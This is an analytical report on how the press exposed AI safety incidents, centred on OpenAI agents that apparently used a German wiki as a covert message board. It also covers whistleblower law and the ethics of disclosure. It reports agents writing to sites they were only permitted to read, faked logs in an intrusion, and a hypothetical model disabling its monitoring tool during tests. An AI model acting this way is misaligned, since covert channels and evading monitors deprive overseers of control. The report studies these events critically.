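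Reuters described visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, which by itself would show only that the company took an interest at some point. SiliconANGLE's dates put the first visit a day before the stop, which makes the visits evidence of an intervention.

The researchers acknowledged that they had only what the agents had written on the wiki. They said that the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives and strategy. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* quoted this caveat. OpenAI probably holds the chain-of-thought records.

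#### What insiders added

The researchers gave their report exclusively to Reuters, which published its story on 4 September 2026, the day they released the report. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter added two claims that they could not have found by searching the web. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

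According to Willison, the stock phrase "people familiar with the matter" means that a news agency has anonymous insiders whom its reporters and editors find credible. Readers cannot tell from the phrase whether the two people were among the four, or whether any of them took part in the discussions they described.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Willison rightly called this denial quite narrow. It covers only the legal team, but Reuters had reported resistance from others as well. It also refers only to investigation of "the incident", while the four people had described efforts to widen an inquiry beyond it. OpenAI could be telling the truth about how its lawyers handled the wiki, and the four people could still be right about the rest. In the words Reuters quoted, the spokesperson did not deny that officials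 had known for weeks.

Some later accounts made the insiders' claims stronger than they were. In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) wrote that OpenAI executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. Reuters had reported that officials kept the incident quiet and that some investigators met resistance, but not that executives had pressured employees. Readers checking how well a claim from anonymous sources has held up should start with the wording of the newsroom that spoke to those sources.

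#### Why Reuters did not show OpenAI the report

OpenAI complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it read the report before publication, and said it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not reviewed. In its story, Reuters gave no reason for refusing.

There is a serious case for sharing it. OpenAI had the logs that could show whether the agents were its own, and four outsiders working from a wiki's edit history might have been mistaken. If the account names had been a hoax, Reuters would have published a false accusation to readers around the world when a day of checking could have ruled it out.

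But a company that has the full report can also publish its own version first, with its own emphasis. It could pressure the researchers or approach the website's owner. The report was also the researchers' work, and they too had declined to share it, so Reuters may not have felt free to pass it on.

Reporters can often avoid this problem by describing each claim to the company without handing over the document. Reuters seems to have done at least some of this, because OpenAI denied the specific claim about its lawyers and said that the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. On the Thursday before publication, OpenAI also cited its own analysis of "the material" to dispute an outside expert's view that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking. It had therefore seen or been told about some of the evidence by then.

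On balance, Reuters' choice was defensible. OpenAI had a fair complaint about the details of a long report, but once it knew which website was involved, it could check its own records to see whether the agents were its own, which was the main question. The researchers also published their data, so others could have corrected any errors. That would have helped OpenAI little if the central claim had been false, and its being true does not show that withholding a report is always safe. The practice is easier to justify when the evidence is already public than when only the reporter has seen it.

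#### OpenAI's acknowledgement

OpenAI confirmed the main finding on 5 September, the day after publication. It said in a post on X that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, and that it and others needed to be more open about such behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer when asked what it had known or why it had waited until after the story to comment.

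OpenAI explained in the post that it had historically treated misalignment mostly as a matter for research publications, and that it saw the wiki activity as another example of behaviour it had already described in them. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, and disclosed it, because the attack had broken the security of two companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* judged the distinction a real one. It is at least a coherent reason for sending the wiki activity to researchers instead of a security team. It is a less convincing reason for not disclosing this particular event, since readers of a general finding that models sometimes evade restrictions would not learn from it that thousands of agents' messages were on a stranger's website. Later in September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing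 misalignment, along with six new cases, as Martin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*.

The acknowledgement settled some of Reuters' claims and left others where they were.

| Claim | Basis when published | Status after OpenAI's responses |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents used DseWiki as a message board | Edit history, which others can check | Confirmed |
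| The agents were OpenAI's | Account names, server logs, visits from OpenAI's network | Confirmed |
| OpenAI had not disclosed the episode | Absence of any announcement | Confirmed |
| The agents' tampering amounted to attempted hacking | Outside expert's reading of the edits | Disputed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigation | Four unnamed people | Denied by OpenAI |
| Other staff resisted a wider inquiry | Four unnamed people | Not specifically denied |
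| Officials kept quiet because of Hugging Face | Two unnamed people | Open; OpenAI said it had treated the matter as research |
| Officials knew weeks before publication | Two unnamed people; visits from OpenAI's network in June | Not denied, but the date is open |

#### When OpenAI learned of it

The date determines how long OpenAI stayed silent and bears on whether it could have tightened its controls before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that Von Arx has said she doubts the attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. Her view is speculative, because public criticism might not have made the company change its tests in two or three weeks.

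The first visits from OpenAI's network came nearly eleven weeks before the Reuters story. The insiders' "weeks" could refer to that date or a much later one. The two accounts are compatible if engineers dealt with the problem in June and senior officials didn't hear about it until the summer, while looking into Hugging Face.

OpenAI may have alluded to the wiki in its correspondence with Congress, but the evidence is inconclusive. Its 31 August answers to questions from Casar included a footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar quoted the footnote two days before the Reuters story. He complained that OpenAI had declined to describe or count those activities. The dates fit the wiki, but the quoted words do not mention it and could refer to other trouble in those months. By Casar's account, OpenAI's agents first breached the company's internet boundary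 on 26 May.

After the story came out, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter in which the senator asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites, and why it had not disclosed this. He asked for an answer by 24 September. Nolan reported that the European Commission said it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when.

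Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, calls the episode a cover-up. He notes that OpenAI left the wiki out of both its technical report of 26 August and its answer to Congress five days later. Willison could not see why a company would try to hide something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. His puzzlement is reasonable, but silence might have worked, because the evidence had been public since May and nobody outside OpenAI had connected it to the company.

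OpenAI's explanation that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face would explain why the technical report left it out, but it explains less well why the answer to Congress did too. Casar had asked how many times models had obtained unauthorised internet access during training or evaluation, and that question arguably covers agents that wrote to websites they had permission only to read. If the insiders are right about what officials knew by then, the omission from the answer was probably deliberate, though the evidence for the motive still comes from two anonymous people.

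#### What other people could check

Because the evidence was public, reporting the story did not depend on the researchers' continued cooperation or on OpenAI's candour. Willison turned the researchers' data into a public, searchable database. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) recounted how volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reported that researchers had found more than 10 previously undisclosed websites. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new evidence pointed to activity before and after the period his group had first described.

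Outsiders can rarely use an anonymous tip to take a story further in this way. The method also finds only what agents leave in public. Volunteers searching a wiki would find nothing from agents that communicate inside a company's own systems, as those in the Hugging Face attack did.

### A scale of confirmation

The evidence for the claims in these stories ranges from one person's word to an outside examination of the company's records.

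| Level | What readers have to go on | What can still be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | One person's account | Error, grievance or a partial view | Wardle's description of how OpenAI first handled his bug report |
| Several sources | Accounts from several people with direct knowledge | They may share one origin or one motive | Resistance to a wider inquiry at OpenAI |
| Document seen | A record from the time, which the reporter has read | The source may have chosen it selectively, or its author may be mistaken | The two employees' emailed warnings |
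| Company confirms | An admission from the party that holds the records | The company admits only part, or adds flattering details | OpenAI's acknowledgement that the wiki agents were its own |
| Independent investigation | Outsiders' examination of the company's records | Narrow scope, little time or company control | The review of the Hugging Face attack |

The levels apply to individual claims, and one article usually contains several. A public trace belongs roughly with documents, and readers can inspect it themselves. Within a level, it also matters whether a source is named. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Times that the company had very bad security and sloppy training practices. He is one person giving an opinion, but because he is named, readers can take into account that he is a longstanding critic of the company.

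A company's confirmation is most convincing when it embarrasses the company. OpenAI confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, though it had strong reason to deny this if it honestly could. The company's statement that it had always regarded the matter as research serves its interests, so the statement deserves no more weight than any other interested party's account.

An older story shows that different parts of a claim can need different sources. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an OpenAI model in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. The newspaper's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* described a group of nine current and former employees who were then publicly accusing OpenAI of recklessness and secrecy. Somebody at OpenAI might well know that the board had not approved a test. Microsoft would know best which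 model it had run in India, so an OpenAI employee's word would be weaker on that point. The claim would belong at one of the two lowest levels if it rested only on insiders' word. The board's records could raise it to the third level, and an admission by Microsoft could raise it to the fourth.

Independent investigation ranks highest because investigators can see what neither reporters nor volunteers can. In the Hugging Face case, for instance, METR and Redwood Research found faked logs that nobody could have learned about from the open web. But OpenAI controlled the scope of that review and, according to Redwood Research's account of the terms, could also redact any non-public information beyond a general description of the scope. The investigators could still say whether they thought anything important had been left out without a description. They also revised the emphasis and tone of their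 text in response to OpenAI's comments.

Casar objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on a company's goodwill for their access and want to keep it. This arrangement gave OpenAI a large say in which questions the investigators could pursue, though it does not mean that they softened their findings, which were damaging. The period they could examine began on 26 June, four days after the agents' main activity on DseWiki had stopped.

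## When an employee may take a safety concern to a reporter

Most of the insiders who told reporters about OpenAI's test monitoring and its handling of the German wiki insisted on anonymity, and they had good legal reason to. In the United States, an employee of an AI company has some legal protection when taking a safety concern to a government official, but almost none when taking it to a newspaper. Britain and the European Union protect disclosure to the press, but mostly for people who have tried other channels first or have a good reason not to.

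### What an employee risks

New employees at AI companies typically sign a confidentiality agreement covering almost all unpublished information they learn at work. An employee who shows a reporter a test result breaks the agreement even if the result has no commercial value, and the company can sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, including true criticism based on public facts.

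Trade-secret law is a separate danger. It protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that the company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method easily fits that description. The bare fact that a model failed a safety test fits it less well, though a company could argue that a rival would learn something from the failure. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to a person who reveals it to a reporter.

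The most likely consequence of going to a reporter is dismissal, since a private American employer can generally fire people for any reason that no law forbids. Dismissal costs employees more in AI than in most industries because so much of their pay is equity, meaning shares or similar stakes that they earn over several years and can sell only at certain times. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. American courts have not settled whether an employee who proves retaliation can recover shares not yet earned. Many employees also hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so losing the job could force them to leave the country.

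Even raising a concern internally can feel risky. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that colleagues who see that nobody can prove retaliation may keep quiet.

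### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later criticised OpenAI's security in the New York Times, had refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this put nearly $2 million at risk.

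Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published a second story based on leaked documents, including incorporation papers that gave the company handling OpenAI's equity broad power to cancel former employees' holdings or block their sale. Altman had signed the papers in April 2023, which does not prove that he had read the relevant clauses but made his denial harder to accept. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from any non-disparagement terms that did not also bind the company.

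OpenAI moved quickly partly because Vox had the contracts, which left little to dispute. The remedy was also easy, since the company could withdraw a threat it said it had never carried out.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. Even if correct, the complaint would have done little for someone who wanted to call a journalist, because a confidentiality clause that unlawfully keeps an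 employee from contacting the SEC can still be enforceable when the employee calls a newspaper.

The reversal removed the threat to people's savings but left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place, and employees still feared retaliation. That same July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Three people, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, told the newspaper that the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. An unnamed representative of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but conceded that it was "not the best way to do it."

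Legislators have since paid more attention to contracts that restrict what employees can disclose. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for his federal bill. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to officials, but neither measure frees employees to speak to reporters.

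### Which disclosures the law protects

Whistleblower laws differ in what an employee may reveal and to whom. The table compares the four that matter most for AI companies.

| Law | Status | Concerns covered | Officials and managers | The press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act | Protected, but only for employees who handle serious safety risks | Not protected |
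| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Breaches of federal law; security weaknesses; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Protected, including for contractors | Not protected |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Protected | Protected on the conditions in Article 15 |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | In force | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health or safety, and some other wrongs | Protected | Protected if reasonable and if further conditions are met |

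#### California and existing federal law

SB 53 lists the people to whom an employee may disclose a concern, and reporters are not among them. The list includes only the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, and a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The law also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across an alarming log is not covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

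Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns about dangers arising from a catastrophic risk and about breaches of the act, according to the bill digest on a CalMatters site. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains that the company must update the employee on its investigation every month. It must also give staff written notice of their rights every year. Monthly updates are useful for a slow-moving problem but of little use to an employee whose company plans to release a model next week.

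Another American law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, may protect employees of publicly traded companies if their concern involves securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. But in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court whose territory includes California ruled that the act did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a Seattle newspaper. The act protects disclosures to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, and the court declined to add the press.

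#### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect disclosures to a similar list of recipients: regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors and colleagues with power to act. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* calls this range very broad. That is fair for officials, but a court that followed the Boeing ruling would probably exclude journalists. In that case, a confidentiality agreement would still bind an employee who talked to a reporter, even though no contract could waive the rights the bill creates.

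The bill's main advance is that an employee would not have to show a violation of law. It covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to remove the condition about the company's response. As drafted, an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could cite almost any response as a defence. They also want the bill to protect disclosure to the public when other channels had failed or would be futile, or when the danger was serious and imminent.

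Federal employees already have a version of this protection, so it is too strong to call it unprecedented in the United States, as they do. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to cut marshals from certain long flights. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure, so whistleblower law could protect it. Extending such a right to employees of private AI companies would be a large step, but Congress could use the federal law as a model.

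The bill could still help reporters indirectly. A member of Congress who receives a protected disclosure can question the company and publish the correspondence, as Casar and Blumenthal did over OpenAI's rogue agents. The member would then decide what to make public.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he sought unanimous consent to pass the bill, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed the bill as pending on 5 November, and Defense Daily's *Kaine* indicated that negotiations on the defence bill were continuing that month. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in early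 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again under a new Democratic majority, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Anthropic has also circulated a draft safety bill that would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

#### Europe and Britain

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, expressly covers public disclosure. A person who goes public keeps legal protection if any one of these conditions holds:

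- The person has reported to a public authority, with or without telling the employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

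An employee who has complained only to a manager does not meet the first condition. When one of the conditions is met, the directive also protects the employee from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement, provided the employee reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

The disclosure must concern a breach of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act. The act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An alarming test result is not itself a breach, but an employee could argue that the company breached this requirement by ignoring the result, even if it had no duty to report it.

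Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 allows a worker to disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a likely danger to somebody's health or safety, even without a breach of the law. For disclosure to the press, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. The worker must usually have raised the matter with the employer or an official regulator already, or reasonably expect retaliation for doing so. If no official regulator covers the matter, a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy the evidence also meets this last requirement. The act relaxes some of these requirements for exceptionally serious failures.

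The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), ruling for an employee of the accounting firm PwC whom a court had fined €1,000 for giving a journalist clients' tax documents. The conduct in the documents was legal. The European Court weighed the public interest in the information against the harm to the employer and clients, and held that information about lawful conduct can be important enough to public debate to justify disclosure.

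These rules matter most to people who work in Europe, including staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. They would do little for someone OpenAI fired in San Francisco.

### What a reporter can do for a source

An employee whom the law does not protect has to rely on anonymity. A reporter's privilege is a legal right to refuse to identify a source, and in the United States its strength depends on the court. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring serious criminal charges. Most federal appeals courts have since recognised a limited privilege in civil cases, under which a company usually has to show that the source's identity matters to its claim and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. Congress has considered a national shield law several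 times, most recently when the House passed one in January 2024 but the Senate did not.

California has one of the strongest protections for journalists' sources: its constitution prevents courts from holding a journalist in contempt for refusing to name one. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple wanted to know who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two websites. A state appeals court blocked its demands and treated the sites' publishers as journalists. But federal courts apply their own rules to claims under federal law, so a company could avoid California's rule by suing over a leak in federal court under the federal trade-secrets statute. Even in the state's courts, a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial can outweigh the protection.

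The privilege also does not protect a source whom the company can identify without the reporter's help. The company controls its own email, chat and document systems and can see who opened a file. If an article describes a meeting that only five people attended, the company already has a short list of suspects. Reporters can reduce the risk by paraphrasing documents, leaving out distinctive details and communicating with sources outside the company's devices. If a newspaper breaks a promise of confidentiality, the source may be able to sue, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), but by then the source's name is public.

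### The last-resort argument

The moral case for going to a reporter starts from the assumption that an employee has a real duty to keep the employer's secrets. The usual argument is that the duty gives way when four premises hold:

1. The harm that the employee fears is serious.
2. The evidence for it is good.
3. The employee has tried internal and official channels, or has good reason to think they would be useless.
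4. The disclosure reveals no more than it needs to.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which applied a similar argument to their industry. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibited criticism about risk, to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed, but argued that until one did, employees should be free to take their concerns to the public.

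This puts the burden on the company, which can limit public disclosure by building a channel that works. The letter leaves open who decides whether a channel is adequate, and a company will tend to rate its own channel more highly than an employee whose warning it has rejected does.

The philosophical literature is older and mostly concerns dangerous products and engineering. Richard De George, in *Business Ethics* (1982), argued that employees may go public if a product threatens serious harm to the public, they have told their superior, and they have exhausted the company's internal procedures. He thought going public is a duty only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and good reason to think that disclosure will bring about the necessary change. The four-premise argument, by contrast, requires good evidence even for going public to be permissible,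 which seems right when the accusation will appear in a newspaper and could ruin people who did nothing wrong.

Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this approach puts too much weight on preventing harm, since many whistleblowers speak too late or fail to prevent any. He argued that whistleblowers are justified by their own part in the wrong, because their work will keep contributing to it if they stay silent. On this view, an engineer who built the safety tests for a model has a stronger reason to speak about the tests' failure than an accountant who overheard a conversation about it. But the engineer could also avoid complicity without going to a reporter, by resigning or refusing to sign off on the tests, which would leave the public no better informed.

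#### Serious harm and trust inside the company

Leaks can make a company less safe. Testing depends on people recording what went wrong and sharing it widely enough for others to fix it. If executives expect every failed test to reach a newspaper, they may restrict access to results or discourage staff from recording them. Sissela Bok, in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), stressed that whistleblowers also break their colleagues' trust and accuse particular people, who may deserve a chance to answer first.

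Leaks can make people inside a company less candid, which is a good reason not to leak ordinary failures. The harm an employee wants to expose should therefore be serious enough to outweigh that loss of candour. This reason is much weaker when managers have already discouraged bad news, because the trust that a leak would damage was not making the company safer.

#### Good evidence and honest mistakes

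An employee may misread what they have seen. A model that switches off a monitoring tool may be evading control or following a badly written instruction. The Gemini intrusions looked different once readers knew that a contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet. Employees who are frightened of AI may be too quick to accept the alarming explanation.

A newsroom's checks help, but a reporter may be no better than the employee at interpreting a technical log. Advice from an independent expert would help more. Gitau and colleagues describe a service, run by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, that lets insiders question experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. The employee does not need to be certain. It should be enough that an informed outsider who saw the same material would also be worried, and that the employee tells the reporter which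 parts are inference.

#### Other channels and lost time

Trying every other channel first takes time that the public may not have. The European directive normally gives an authority three months to respond, but OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week. A developer could therefore finish testing a model and release it long before the authority had to respond. An employee who complains internally can also become an obvious suspect if an article appears later.

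Requiring an employee to try other channels first is reasonable if "trying" means giving each channel a reasonable chance in the time available. An employee who learns of a problem months before release should normally use the internal process. Someone who learns of it the day before may have time only for one urgent message to an executive. The European and British laws both make allowances of this sort, which is more sensible than requiring an employee to exhaust every procedure.

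#### Limited disclosure and dangerous detail

Some safety facts are dangerous to publish. An account of exactly how a model got past a monitoring system could help others do the same, and a transcript in which a model gives useful advice on making a weapon would be worse. The employee cannot take the material back once a reporter has it, and newsrooms do not always protect sensitive files well.

The fourth premise can also conflict with the second, because the less an employee shows a reporter, the harder it is for the newsroom to check the claim. The employee could show enough to prove that the event happened and that managers knew, but withhold the method. An independent specialist could examine the rest in confidence and tell the newsroom whether the account is accurate. If even that would be too dangerous, the employee should go to a government body that can handle the material, even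 if it responds slowly.

### An invented case

Suppose an engineer maintains the computers that a Californian laboratory uses to test its models. In six of 200 test runs, a new model switches off the tool that records its actions, finishes its task and switches the tool back on. The engineer's manager calls this behaviour a quirk of the test environment. The laboratory plans to release the model in four weeks. Nobody has been hurt, no law requires the company to report the behaviour, and no agency can delay the release.

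The first premise holds only conditionally. A model that hides its actions in a test might also hide them when it has access to a customer's systems, where the consequences could be grave, but this has not happened. The evidence is also still too weak. The recording tool may have been interfering with the task, in which case the model was careless to switch it off but perhaps not evasive. The engineer should ask a colleague to repeat the runs with a tool that does not interfere. If the behaviour disappears, there is no case for going to a reporter.

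If it continues, the engineer should write to the safety team and the executive responsible for the release and ask for an answer within a week. The official route is weaker because no agency has jurisdiction, but it still has some value. California's attorney general can receive the information, and a member of Congress can question the company, though neither could order it to wait. Since they have no power to solve the problem, the engineer has little reason to wait months for them to try.

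If the company postpones the release or fixes the problem, the engineer should keep the matter confidential. The public might still benefit from knowing about the test, as it did when the Wall Street Journal reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that alone probably doesn't justify breaking a promise. If the company goes ahead without a serious answer, the four premises hold well enough, so the engineer may tell a reporter that the model disabled its monitoring in some tests, that managers knew, and that they kept the release date. The reporter does not need to publish how the model did it. On De George's account, this disclosure would be permissible, but it would be a duty only if the engineer had convincing documents and a realistic hope of changing the decision.

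The engineer's legal case would be weaker. SB 53 would not protect the conversation with the reporter, and it might not protect a letter to the attorney general either, because the engineer's job is maintaining computers. The federal bill, if Congress passed it, could protect a letter to a senator, though the company would argue that the manager's explanation was an appropriate response. In London, the engineer could argue that the model was likely to endanger somebody's safety and that the employer had already heard the concern, but a tribunal might find the danger too speculative. In Paris, the engineer would need to show reasonable grounds for believing that the company had breached the AI Act, and that the danger was imminent or that the authorities were unlikely to address it effectively.

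In California, the engineer would therefore rely mostly on anonymity to keep the job, but the laboratory could narrow down its suspects by checking who had opened the records of those six runs.

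## How often the press is first, and by how much

No study has yet measured how often newsrooms are the first to publish safety-relevant facts about AI companies, or how much sooner the public learns them as a result. The dates of a few well-documented cases show how long some companies stayed silent. The best evidence on rates comes from research on corporate fraud and from two studies published in 2026 that checked recorded AI incidents against what companies told investors.

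### Disclosure delay and lead time

Disclosure delay is the time between a company learning a fact and the public learning it. The end date is usually easy to find because articles and announcements are dated. The start date is harder to find, partly because the evidence is in the company's own records and partly because companies learn things in stages. For example, a monitoring tool might raise an alert, an engineer might take a week to work out what happened, and an executive might hear about it a week after that. The delay is two weeks longer when counted from the alert than when counted from the day the executive heard.

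Lead time is how much earlier the public learned a fact through the press than it would have otherwise. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require knowing when the fact would have come out if no newsroom had published it. Suppose a company learns of a break-in on 1 March and a newspaper reports it on 1 June. The disclosure delay is three months, whatever the company was planning. The lead time is one week if the company had scheduled an announcement for 8 June, but it may have no limit if the company had decided never to say anything.

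A long delay is therefore weak evidence of a long lead time. Better evidence includes the company's plans at the time, whether a court or researcher was about to publish the same fact, and how other companies handled similar news. Even with this evidence, averaging lead times across cases makes little sense, because one fact that would never have come out makes the average infinite. A more useful measure is the probability that each fact would have come out anyway within, say, a year.

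The public can also learn something sooner when reporters' questions prompt a company to publish before the press does. The press has no lead time when someone else discloses first unprompted, as the Australian government seems to have done about the Medicare portal.

### Dates in four cases

The table gives dates for three facts that newsrooms disclosed, with the Hugging Face intrusion for comparison. The ranges reflect uncertainty about when the company learned of the event.

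| Case | Event | Company learned | Officials told | Public told, and by whom | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker at OpenAI | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Law enforcement not told | 4 July 2024, The New York Times | 14 to 18 months |
| Gemini intrusions | May 2026 | Late July 2026, by Google's account | Federal authorities; date not public | 18 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal | 7 to 8 weeks |
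| German wiki | 11 May to 2 July 2026 | Between 21 June and some weeks before the story | European Commission; date not public | 4 September 2026, Reuters and the researchers | About 2 to 11 weeks |
| OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face intrusion | 8 to 13 July 2026 | 17 to 21 July 2026 | Law enforcement and others; dates not public | 21 July 2026, OpenAI | 4 days at most |

#### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

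The longest delay in the table is for a breach by a human hacker. Early in 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, in a story that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Executives told employees at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

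The Times published its story about the OpenAI breach on 4 July 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Hacker Stole Details of OpenAI's Tech*. OpenAI had not publicly reported the breach before then (Fortune, 2024). The company had stayed silent for 14 months, counting from the end of April 2023, or 18 months if executives already knew in January 2023.

This was relevant to safety even though no AI system misbehaved, which means it was not an AI incident as defined here. It showed that an outsider could get at a leading developer's secrets, which is some reason to worry about more dangerous thefts, such as the theft of a model's weights.

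Two people familiar with the matter explained the executives' reasoning to the Times. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The lack of stolen customer information is a fair reason for not notifying customers. The belief about the hacker is a weaker reason, because the FBI can investigate a hacker's foreign ties better than a software company can, and OpenAI reached its conclusion without telling the FBI about the breach.

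Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to keep foreign spies out. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, and he alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the Times published its story. Without that story, he might eventually have said more, or another newsroom might have followed up his remark. But OpenAI would probably never have published the details, because its reasons for silence would have been as strong in 2025 as they were in 2023.

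#### Estimating the other lead times

In the Gemini case, Google stayed silent even after Anthropic had announced similar intrusions, so it might never have said anything without the press. But reporters had already named Irregular as the link between three other laboratories, and one of those reporters might soon have asked whether Google was a customer too. So the Journal may have been only a little ahead of rival newsrooms, even if the press as a whole was far ahead of any announcement by Google. The lead over Google matters more for judging how much the public depends on the press.

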